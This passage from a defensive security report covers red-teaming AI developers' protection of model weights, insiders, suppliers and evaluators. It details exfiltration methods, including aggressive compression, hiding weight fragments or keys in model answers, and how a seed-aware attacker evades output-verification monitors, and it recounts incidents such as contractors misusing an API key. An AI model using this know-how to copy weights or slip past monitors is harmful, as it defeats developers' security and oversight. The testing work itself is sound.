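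The control group also needs permission from outside the company. Many developers rent their computing power, so a test attack on their weights may pass through a cloud provider's machines, and some of the people who could detect it work for the provider. The ECB recommends that banks include the right to test in their contracts with suppliers. Without proper permission, a tester in Britain may be committing a crime under the Computer Misuse Act.

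### How long and how often

Few red teams can spend as much effort as the attackers they imitate. Five people attacking for TIBER-EU's minimum of 12 weeks put in 60 person-weeks. An OC3 operation on RAND's scale, with ten professionals working for several months, takes about 170 person-weeks if "several" means four. An OC4 operation, with a hundred specialists working for a year, takes 5,200. The five-person test therefore reproduces about a third of a criminal gang's effort and about 1 per cent of an intelligence agency's. Leg-ups make up some of the difference. The Bank of England also asks testers what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources.

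A short test costs less, is easier to keep secret, and produces results before the system has changed. But a team with only three weeks has to move fast, which makes it easier to detect. Defenders who catch it may still miss an intruder who waits a month between steps.

The three-year interval suits AI developers least of anything in the financial sector's testing model. The ECB justifies it by the cost and effort of each test, but in three years a developer may replace its models, chips and cloud providers. It would be better to run one long secret exercise about once a year, and a short assumed-breach test whenever the developer moves model weights to a new location or changes who can access them.

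### When to stop

In both schemes, the control group can halt the test at any time. It should agree in advance on the reasons for halting, such as damage to a live system or signs of a real intruder. To tell a real intruder from the red team, the control group needs an up-to-the-minute record of everything the testers do.

Contracts under TIBER-EU must also list what the red team may never do, including destroying equipment, attacking systems outside the agreed scope, and blackmailing, threatening or bribing staff. Real attackers bribe people, so a developer concerned about bribery has to test that step differently, for instance with a volunteer who plays the corrupt employee.

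The exercise can continue after the red team is caught. If a defender identifies the red team beyond doubt, the control group can propose a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the ECB allows the red team and the defenders to finish the scenario together, and that time still counts towards the 12 weeks. If the exercise stopped at the first detection, the developer would not learn whether the next defence worked.

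The defenders' reaction can do more damage than the attack. Staff who believe that a thief is copying the weights may call the police or cut the power to a training cluster. The ECB wants members of the control group at the top of the bank's incident-reporting chain, so that they hear of such plans in time to prevent them. An AI developer's control group should not step in too early, because a test is especially useful for learning whether staff would dare to interrupt an expensive training run. The group should let staff reach the decision, note the time, and intervene just before they carry it out.

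### Stand-ins for the real weights

Financial regulators want testers to attack live systems, because a copy rarely has the same forgotten accounts and hastily chosen settings as the original. If an attack would be destructive, the Bank of England lets testers stop once they could launch it. The equivalent for model weights is to stop once the red team can read the files. This is safe, but it doesn't test the defences against copying the files out.

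If the red team took the real weights, the test would create the unprotected copy that the developer fears. The usual solution is to test the real systems but have the red team target a decoy file of the same size and format, which the developer puts in the same storage as the weights. The red team may send the decoy only to a server that the developer controls.

A file of random numbers can stand in for the secret weights in many tests, and a leak would do no harm. The weights of an already published model are a little more realistic. They compress about as well as secret weights, which affects how long the transfer takes, and the red team can run the model after the transfer to prove that the copy is complete.

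A decoy is useful only if it has the same protection as the real weights. If the access system treats it as ordinary data, the red team may get it by a route that would never lead to the weights. The decoy also needs a plausible owner. Engineers who find several terabytes of a model nobody has heard of will either delete it or ask questions, so a member of the control group should have a routine explanation ready.

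Tampering is harder to stage safely. An attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars' worth of computing, so Banerjee and Aarne would use replica training pipelines, separate clusters and representative saved versions of a model. They are not confident that this is realistic enough. They also don't know how to test poisoning of the earliest stage of training. Later stages may remove the planted behaviour, and if they don't, the company may have to start training again.

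A developer can get around part of this by splitting the test. On the live system, the red team shows that it can slip a harmless, marked document into the training data, and the control group removes the document before any model is trained on it. On the replica, a different team finds out what a malicious document in the same place would have done.

### What RAND and the draft SL5 standard require

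RAND's 2024 security levels fit this approach fairly well. SL3 requires an outside red team that can read the company's designs and code, so it knows more than most teams that test banks. From SL4 upwards, the red team's target is the model weights.

A threat-led test modelled on CBEST takes nine to 12 months, and RAND allows another six to 12 months for putting its SL3 controls in place. A developer that finished the controls before preparing the test would wait between 15 months and two years for its first result. It would do better to choose the testers and scenarios while engineers are still installing the controls.

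The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues contains no red-team requirement of its own. It requires companies to test whether data can leave the protected network, but lets each company decide how often. Companies must also check a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, to confirm, for example, that the chips reject unsigned software. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the full standard will build on existing US government requirements, so it may still include red-teaming.

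The same draft would make a secret red-team exercise awkward to run. The protected network has no outside connections, so testers cannot attack it from their own offices. Anyone without the company's highest clearance needs a constant escort in the rooms that house the network, and the company logs everything they do there. An outside red team would therefore need either cleared testers or an escort who belongs to the control group. Only software that the company has tested and signed may run next to the weights, but signing the red team's tools would let the testers skip the step most worth testing. The draft is meant to get slow work started early, so it should arguably include arrangements for testers.

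### Who can imitate a state

In-house testers know the systems, are available all year and can repeat an attack the day after an engineer changes something. But they also know which alarms exist, so they are poor at imitating an outside attacker. The ECB allows in-house red teams only in exceptional cases. The team must have a leader and at least two other members, all with a year or more at the company and none on the incident response team. A bank that has used in-house testers twice in a row must then bring in external ones, and under DORA the largest banks cannot use in-house testers at all.

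Contractors bring an outside perspective and experience from other companies, but they cannot fully imitate the most capable states. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want US intelligence agencies to attack developers' infrastructure, while private machine-learning security firms try to corrupt the models. They divide the work because few people know how to both break into networks and poison a model. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. From the third year, it could become compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure.

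Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on American military networks and critical infrastructure. It exposed serious weaknesses and helped bring about what later became US Cyber Command, which shows that a government exercise can force institutions to act. It is weaker evidence that testers need an intelligence agency's secret methods, because the team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment.

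An agency would have reason to keep its best methods out of such a test, since every use risks exposing them. It might also prefer not to disclose a flaw it could exploit elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified, with anonymised lessons shared among the participating companies. Classification keeps the results from other attackers, but it could also prevent engineers without security clearance from seeing the details they need to make repairs.

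For most developers, the practical substitute is to give ordinary testers what a state would already have. If a contractor can't find an unknown flaw in a server's software, the control group can give it the access that such a flaw would have provided. Similarly, when testers report a flaw and the firm repairs it before the attack begins, CBEST may let them simulate the flaw so that they are not disadvantaged by reporting it. Giving testers this access shows what would happen after a state got in, but not how likely a state is to get in or whether the defenders would notice attackers who are far better at hiding.

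### Independence and the map of weaknesses

Outside testers have less reason than employees to protect colleagues or managers. But the company still pays them, and it can weaken a test without lying. The Bank of England requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has left vulnerable systems out of scope, warned its defenders, or pressed for a positive outcome. A developer that commissions its own test has no such overseer unless it appoints one. It could choose someone who does not report to the head of security and let the testers speak to that person directly.

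Thiergart and colleagues face the same problem with buildings. Their draft lets a company's own security chief certify its protected sites, and they list as an open question whether that provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Using independent testers means that outsiders end up with a description of how to steal from the company. A security firm that tests several AI developers may hold one for each, which would make it a very attractive target for attackers. TIBER-EU contracts require the testers to protect information at least as strictly as the bank does, to destroy data afterwards and to report any breach they suffer. In CBEST, firms remove names, server details and similar material from reports before sending them to the regulator.

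An AI developer can go further and have the testers work on its own computers, so that their notes stay on site. It could also split a pathway between two firms so that neither knows all of it, but then nobody would test the whole pathway. A team of in-house and outside testers is often a better compromise. The ECB recommends that in-house testers work with at least one experienced manager from outside, who can challenge their assumptions without taking files off site.

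The danger from a leaked report also depends on how quickly the developer fixes the weaknesses it describes. Whether insiders or outsiders wrote it, the report stays useful to a thief until the developer repairs those flaws, which could take a week or a year. Keeping outsiders away does not fix the flaws, and a capable attacker may find them without the report.

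## Testing whether model weights can be copied out

To steal model weights over a network, an attacker has to find a copy, gain read access to it, and move it out before anyone stops the transfer. Developers put barriers at all three points. A red team can test each barrier separately or try to steal a decoy file by getting past all three. Either way, the developer should decide beforehand what result counts as a pass.

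### Where the weights are

While a model is in training, the software saves full copies of it, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of computing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that these copies are portable and that existing security standards do not cover access to them well enough. After training, engineers copy the finished weights to the clusters where researchers test and adjust the model, and to the servers that handle customer requests.

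The customer-facing servers are the hardest to protect because they constantly hold the weights in usable form and must send data to the outside world. One model may also run in several places. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists four ways to reach its main models: directly from the company, or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each extra set of servers that holds the weights needs the same protection as the first.

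The simplest barrier is therefore to keep few copies. RAND observed in 2024 that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights. A researcher can study a model's answers by sending it questions through a software interface, as a customer does, without access to the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic considered a pilot that would route all its staff's work with models, including training, through such interfaces. It chose two other projects in April, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its security plans.

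### Anthropic's published controls

Anthropic's barriers are a convenient example because the company has described them publicly several times. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced more than 100 new security controls alongside the release of Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's own tier of protection, different from RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed it to stop most thieves, such as criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not states that single the company out.

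The February 2026 report names ten controls that protect the weights:

| Control | What it does | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound limits | Cap how fast data can leave sensitive networks | A quick or unnoticed transfer of the weights |
| Two-party approval | Makes a second employee approve each request for access | A thief with one stolen account |
| Approved software only | Lets employees' devices run only listed programs | Malware, however it arrives |
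| Hardware security keys | Tie each login to a physical key and the genuine website | Logins stolen through fake websites |
| Device authorisation | Admits only devices that the company manages | Logins from the thief's own computer |
| Storage restrictions | Block attempts to save weights outside approved locations | Stray copies |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | Long use of a stolen login |
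| Network separation | Divides sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | An intruder who moves in from a weaker system |
| Central monitoring | Gathers records and flags unusual patterns | Attacks that nobody would notice on one machine |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive requests from outside approved networks | Use of stolen credentials from elsewhere |

Several of these controls matter only if another one fails. If a thief gets past the hardware key by stealing an open login session, the network source rules should make that session useless on the thief's own machines, and the hourly limit should soon end it. Two-party approval is stricter than it appears in the table. In the 2025 version, an employee who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical key, give a reason, and get another person's permission at that moment, and the permission expired automatically.

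Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing the code that handles weights and security. Some changes need extra reviewers, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it harder for an attacker to insert malicious code.

A security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds the same ten controls in the company's next report. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without indicating which six, so outsiders know that most of the controls have some unpublished limitation. A red team working for Anthropic should ask for those six caveats first.

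### Isolated networks and confidential computing

The strictest form of network separation is an isolated network with no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In an October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototypes and planned to run trained models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic used the prototypes to measure how much isolation slows staff down and did not give them matching physical security, so they are evidence that people can work this way, but not that the isolation would stop a thief. The same update added goals for physical security at Anthropic's own data centres and for the security of the machines it runs there.

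A network that serves customers cannot be completely closed. RAND's August 2026 design for secure data centres uses data diodes, devices that physically let data through in only one direction. A diode can let customers' questions in without letting anything out. The answers have to leave by another route, which the developer has to control in some other way.

Confidential computing protects the weights from people who control the machine, such as a cloud provider's administrators. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in memory, and only a protected part of the hardware can use them. A key server releases the decryption key only if the hardware proves that it is running unaltered software.

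This technique is promising but not yet routine for the largest models. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of its use throughout model development as a possible project, but did not choose that project. *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the American think tank IAPS, recommends that the US government prioritize research on confidential computing and launch a small pilot with industry to find out what advanced protection for running models would cost.

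### How long it takes to copy the weights

An outbound limit works even if every earlier barrier has failed, because the weights are large. The transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a home broadband line, the transfer takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days.

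That is long enough only if the defenders notice the transfer and cut the connection before it finishes. At the higher speed, a transfer that starts at six on Friday evening ends at about half past two on Sunday afternoon. If nobody reads the alarm until Monday, the limit has not helped. At the lower speed, the thief has to stay hidden for half a year. But 1 megabit per second is only about 11 gigabytes a day, which may never set off an alarm that looks for sudden jumps in traffic, so the defenders also need some way to notice a slow transfer.

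These times also assume that the thief takes the largest model, uncompressed, through a single exit. Changing any of these assumptions shortens the theft:

| What the thief takes | Data to move | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| The weights at a quarter of their size | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
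| The weights at a sixteenth of their size | 125 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| A smaller model | 200 gigabytes | 4.4 hours | 19 days |
| The full weights, through ten exits with this limit on each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 19 days |
| A sixteenth of the size, through ten such exits | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

Companies already compress models to a half or a quarter of their size to run them more cheaply. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) went further by not requiring the compressed model to run efficiently, since a thief can unpack it later and repair the damage with more training. They report sixteenfold compression of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual learned numbers). After repair, the model scored 54.9 per cent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original.

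The evidence for larger models is weaker. Roughly tenfold compression cut the score of a 7-billion-parameter model, which got much less repair training, from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, because the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals, but they did not test how well the compressed model worked. Sixteenfold is a reasonable figure for planning, though nobody has shown publicly that it holds for a frontier model.

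A developer can control the number of exits more easily than how far its weights can be compressed. Limiting each exit does not limit the total, and developers add exits whenever they add a data centre or a provider. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time, so the theft would be over before a person could react.

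Low limits are practical only where little data needs to leave. A research cluster might manage with 1 megabit per second, but a popular chatbot could not. Brown and colleagues' model of theft assumes about 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That text comes to about 3 terabytes a day, more than the entire AI model in the table, and serving images or video takes far more.

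### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls a server could try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, since those have to be sent out. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take by dividing the compressed size of the model by the amount of data the thief could hide each day. If the defenders have the same chance *p* of noticing each day, the thief's chance of going unnoticed for *T* days is (1 − *p*) to the power *T*.

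By Brown and colleagues' figures for a text-only service and a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If defenders have a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each day, as the paper assumes, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25 per cent to 83 per cent. If the daily chance were 2 per cent, the thief would succeed only about 2 per cent of the time even with compression. The result therefore depends heavily on the daily chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues had to guess. A developer can start to measure it by having a red team run a slow transfer for several weeks.

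Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed fixes the random choices. A trusted second server can therefore repeat a request with the same seed and compare the results. Hiding data in an answer changes some of its tokens, which the comparison can reveal. The comparison must allow for some mismatches, because tiny numerical differences between machines also change a token occasionally.

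In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, this check limited a thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing data. For example, if a service sends out about one terabyte a day, the check would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. If the thief could also compress the weights sixteenfold, the theft would take only about 12 days, so a developer should not count on the longer figure.

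How well the check works varies from one model to another. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below about 1 per cent. When the simulated attacker did not know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm on all four models tested, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data where innocent mismatches were most likely. The monitor always caught this attacker on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but never did so within 250 answers on another model at 0.030 bits per token. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for each model and each system that runs it.

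At 0.030 bits per token, leaking two terabytes would take more than 500 trillion tokens, so a leak this slow hardly threatens the weights directly. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or 6,400 words, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights might need only that key. Testers should therefore try to leak a harmless dummy key as well as a large file.

By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype of a related check on its live systems. The check confirms that answers come from a particular set of weights, mainly to detect tampering. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, which exposed one very rare, harmless fault. Nobody had planted the fault, so catching it is some evidence that the signing works on real traffic, but a thief trying to avoid detection would be much harder to catch.

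### A test for each barrier

The table below gives a test for each of the seven main barriers. In every test, the red team uses a decoy or a harmless program, and the control group keeps the records.

| Barrier | Objective | Evidence | Pass criterion | Usual false comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies | Find a usable copy that is not in the inventory | A search of all storage, backups and providers | No unlisted copies, and full protection on every listed one | Searching the main cluster but not a new cloud provider |
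| Two-party approval | Read the decoy with only one person's account | Every read of the file, matched to an approval | No unapproved read, and access that ends on time | Checking people's requests but not the programs that read weights automatically |
| Approved software only | Run a harmless unlisted program | The block and the alarm on each type of machine | A block everywhere, and an alarm that reaches the defenders | Testing laptops but not the servers that hold weights |
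| Hardware keys | Log in without the physical key | Login records for every route, including account recovery | No access by any route | Testing the normal login page while the help desk resets accounts by phone |
| Network separation | Reach the weight servers from each less sensitive network | Connection records from both ends | Only the connections on the approved list succeed | Checking the network diagram instead of the traffic |
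| Outbound limits | Send the decoy out through all exits at once | Data received outside, and the times of the alarm and the cut-off | Less than the agreed amount leaves | Testing one exit at a time |
| Confidential computing | Obtain the decoy's key on a machine with altered software | The key server's records | No key released | Testing only the newest chips when older ones also run the model |

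Most of these falsely reassuring results come from testing the protected route and missing another one. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists three ways an attacker could bypass the main security system: a mistake in its settings, an extra copy of the weights with weaker protection, and an alternative way to log in.

Adding a new cloud provider can create all three problems at once, because engineers have to set up permissions again, copy the weights across, and often create temporary accounts for the setup. According to the blogger's account of the August report, Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity. In its 2025 report, the company requires partners to have equivalent controls, but a contract is evidence only of what a partner has promised. The developer should run every test in the table at a new provider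 before the real weights arrive, so that a failure only causes a delay.

Exceptions to security controls need the same attention. In 2025 Anthropic said one of its next steps was to reduce exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them. Any large company has some, for instance for an old program that would stop working if it needed approval for each read. The control group should give the red team a list of these exceptions, because a test that avoids them would be run against stricter controls than a thief would face.

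The evidence for a pass also has to show that the barrier stopped the red team. If the red team cannot read the decoy, the reason may be two-party approval, or somebody may have mistyped the file's location. A simple check is to repeat the attempt with proper approval. If that attempt succeeds, the approval rule probably blocked the first one.

### A pass mark for the whole pathway

A developer also needs to test the barriers together, by giving the red team permission to read the decoy and having it try to get the decoy out. The best pass mark is a limit on how much data the red team gets out. Even if defenders notice a theft within a day, a thief moving data at 100 megabits per second could already have taken more than a terabyte.

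The developer sets the mark by starting from the smallest copy that would be useful to a thief. For the two-terabyte model, sixteenfold compression makes this 125 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so the developer might allow no more than a fifth, or 25 gigabytes, to leave before the defenders cut the connection. The defenders would then have 33 minutes from the start of the transfer at 100 megabits per second, or about 56 hours at 1 megabit per second.

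The same calculation can set the limit. If an exercise shows that the defenders need two days to notice the transfer, agree on what it is and cut the connection, the limit has to be about 1.2 megabits per second across all exits combined. If the business needs more than that, the defenders must respond faster or the developer must inspect the outgoing data. The control group should time the alarm, the decision and the cut-off separately, because a slow decision needs a different fix from a missing alarm.

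The result can be misleading if the test runs only at quiet times or leaves out compression. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Alarms that work on a quiet weekend could therefore fail during a large training run, so the developer should test at busy times too. Compression matters because a thief who shrinks the weights before sending them has to do a lot of computing on the developer's own machines, which gives the defenders another chance to notice. Brown and colleagues leave this out of their estimate, but a red team can include it by compressing the decoy on the same servers.

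If a theft succeeds anyway, the developer will want to know which copy leaked. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when the developer made a copy. Adding it to one layer of a small model took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The developer can add this to the exercise with little extra work by marking each decoy differently. After the exercise, the red team retrains a stolen decoy and tries to erase the mark, and the defenders have to work out where the decoy came from.

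## Testing insiders, suppliers and outside partners

Most barriers around model weights work by distinguishing authorised people from everyone else. They do much less against an engineer who already has permission, a contractor who rates the model's answers, or an outside evaluator invited to examine it. An attacker can recruit or trick one of these people, or become one. These pathways are harder to test than a network because the early steps of a theft may look exactly like normal work, and the testers have to test colleagues as well as machines.

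### Why theft can look like work

A researcher who opens a file she has permission to open does nothing unusual, so she is less likely than an intruder to set off an alarm. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of a Google engineer for moving AI trade secrets from the company's network to his personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He may have had good reason to read some of those documents, but not to copy them to a personal account, so a tester should try to repeat the copying.

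Monitoring staff is difficult mainly because thieves are rare. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees, two of whom are stealing, and an alarm that each month flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of honest staff. In a typical month it flags both thieves and about 40 honest people. Investigators who keep clearing innocent colleagues will soon investigate less carefully. A red-team exercise measures only the detection rate. The developer has to count the alarms in an ordinary month to find the false-alarm rate, and it needs both rates to judge whether anyone would act on an alarm about a real thief.

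A test can show what a bribed employee could take and how long it would be before somebody noticed, but not how many employees would accept a bribe, because testers aren't allowed to offer real ones.

### Auditing access, then using it

The cheapest first step is an access audit. For each sensitive asset, the auditor compares three lists: who needs access for their work, whose accounts give them access, and who used that access in the past three months. If 60 people need the training code for the newest model and 400 can open it, the developer can remove 340 people's access before paying for a red team.

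The list of people who can open the code is the hardest to draw up because some have access only indirectly. An employee may belong to a group that is itself a member of a group with access. A help desk worker may be able to reset the password of someone with access. An engineer may be able to start a program whose own account can read the files. An auditor who checks only the files' list of permitted users will miss all three.

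An audit can find every permission in order and still miss how much one account can access. A Reuters report in The Indian Express describes years of internal warnings about security at OpenAI and says the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could therefore see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

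An assumed-breach exercise can measure this kind of exposure. The control group gives a tester an ordinary engineer's account, the AI search tools that all staff have, and two days to write the best description they can of how the company trains its newest model. A senior researcher who knows the real method then estimates how many months the description would save a rival. The control group can repeat the exercise with accounts from sales, recruitment and a contractor to find out which roles have access to too much information.

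A staff volunteer is often better at playing the thief than an outside tester with the same account, who would spend the first week learning what any employee knows. A volunteer can also test two-party approval by asking colleagues to approve access to a decoy file for a plausible but wrong reason. If one colleague in five says yes, a thief who can ask five in turn has a 67 per cent chance of getting approval, unless somebody who refuses also tells the security team. The control group should count these reports as well as the refusals. It should also run the exercise once with two volunteers working together, since two-party approval offers no protection if both parties are dishonest.

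### The recording device at OpenAI

Some valuable information never passes through an access system because people say it aloud. On 13 October 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against an OpenAI engineer, accusing him of using a hidden device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and a court has yet to test the allegations.

Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* describes the criminal complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper in a USB port behind a conference-room television. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had recorded an engineer near it about six times that month, although he was not authorised to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated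 recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) adds that OpenAI believes the recorder was planted around 28 September, and that on 5 October security staff found a bag containing the engineer's wallet, ID and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

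The case has since become less clear. A judge refused bail on 19 October, after prosecutors described the engineer's contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family and his one-way ticket to Riyadh. His lawyers responded that he had bought the family's tickets for paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

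In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November the same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At that hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

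Whatever the verdict, OpenAI found a recorder in a room where executives discussed research and product plans. Controls on the model weights would not have kept it out. A test designer could estimate how long such a device would go undetected by hiding a harmless dummy of the same size in each of 20 meeting rooms. If each weekly search finds 30 per cent of the remaining dummies, about five will still be in place after four weeks.

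The time it takes to find one recording device is a poor measure of the time it takes to detect the person who planted it. OpenAI found the recorder after about two days, but if the prosecutor is right about dozens of recorded meetings, the recording probably went on for longer or in other places too.

According to the complaint, the engineer prepared by using a workplace tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars. A developer could test for this by having a volunteer make similar searches and then walk into a restricted room several times, while the control group records whether anybody asks why. Each search is innocent by itself, so the developer should first check how many honest employees make the same ones.

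Managers can use a tabletop exercise to rehearse what comes after such a discovery, including whether to remove the device or leave it and watch, when to call the police, and how long a suspect keeps access to the company's systems. Allegedly, nine days passed between the discovery and the arrest, and the engineer was still in the building on the fifth day. It is useful to settle in advance who may cut off an employee's access and whether they can make it look like a routine fault. Managers should run the exercise again with an innocent suspect, because a company that has practised only for guilty ones may seriously harm a loyal employee.

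### Limits on deceiving staff

The dummy recorders must have no microphone, because in California it is generally a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, and a manager's permission does not replace that consent. Real attackers also use employees' home computers and personal phones, but a company can authorise attacks only on its own machines, so testers need volunteers for those steps. Testers also may not pose as federal officers, even though a call from a supposed immigration official might work very well on a foreign researcher.

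US employment law generally bars employers from treating people differently because of their national origin, so a developer that responded to the OpenAI case by aiming its insider tests at staff from particular countries could break the law. Those tests would also leave out most of the employees whom an attacker could trick or pay.

Some lawful tests do more harm than good. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent its staff a test email that promised a $650 holiday bonus, and later apologised. Employees who feel cheated have less reason to report the next suspicious message. It is safer to avoid bait about pay, health, family or immigration status, to explain the test afterwards, and to give managers team results without names. The control group should agree beforehand on what testers will do if they find real misconduct, and give every volunteer a signed letter in case a guard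 catches them.

Testing a reporting channel needs similar care. A volunteer can report a worry to a manager, to the security desk and through the anonymous line, while the control group times how long each report takes to reach someone who can act. Each report should name an invented person or another volunteer, because a false accusation can follow a real employee for years. A tester should also try to identify the volunteer who used the anonymous line from the company's records. If the tester succeeds, the line would not protect a real informant's anonymity.

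### Suppliers and the key to Mythos Preview

A developer usually knows much less about its suppliers' staff than about its own. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers write and rate model answers for use in training, which is known as data labelling. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August disclosure about them. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and the vendors vetted them. Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

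That makes it far easier to get in through a vendor than to get an agent hired at an average technology company. RAND's experts thought only states had much chance of placing an agent through hiring.

In April 2026 a few contractors at these vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. With the key, they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was then in limited release. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* probably describes the same incident.

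The 90-minute response is impressive, but the contractors had already been able to reach the model for about 336 hours. Anthropic would have had an excellent result in a test timed from when the security team got the alarm. The control group should start timing at the first misuse and not send a tip. In a separate test, a volunteer at the vendor can report a problem in plain language, without technical proof, to see whether the message reaches anyone who understands it.

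The timing also suggests that Mythos Preview became reachable through an existing security hole, so a developer should repeat its supplier tests whenever it adds a model. A tester logs in as a contractor, tries every key the platform exposes and lists the models that respond. The supplier passes if only the assigned models respond.

Anthropic has since written that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so a red team that relied on the report would probably not have tested them. The setting that switched off the biological-weapons filters on those platforms also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. A tester could have found both faults by sending a harmless phrase that the filter should block and then looking for the record. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with one of its models, which flagged 1,197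 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

A supplier's contract should grant the right to test and specify which systems are in scope, who at the supplier will know about the test, how testers must treat other customers' data, whether subcontractors are included, and how soon the supplier must fix what the testers find. If the supplier's management agrees, a tester can also apply for a contractor's job under their real name, with an invented former employer on the CV. Being hired would show that the supplier did not check the CV properly.

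A small labelling firm will probably accept these terms to keep a large customer. A big software company may refuse and offer an auditor's report instead, but the developer can still test its own side of the connection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how thieves in 2025 stole login tokens for Drift, a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft, and used them to take data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Each customer could have checked how much data a stolen Drift token would expose, even though it could not easily have tested Salesloft itself.

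### Outside evaluators and RUSI's matrix

The study by Hurel and colleagues is mainly about independent evaluators, who test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published it with funding from Google. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts.

The study describes a deadlock in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators then lack the information they need for a proper test. Evaluators who can only send questions to a model see its answers but may be wrong about what caused them. Access to the weights would let them investigate the cause, but might also let them copy the weights. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving evaluators "sufficient access" but does not define the term.

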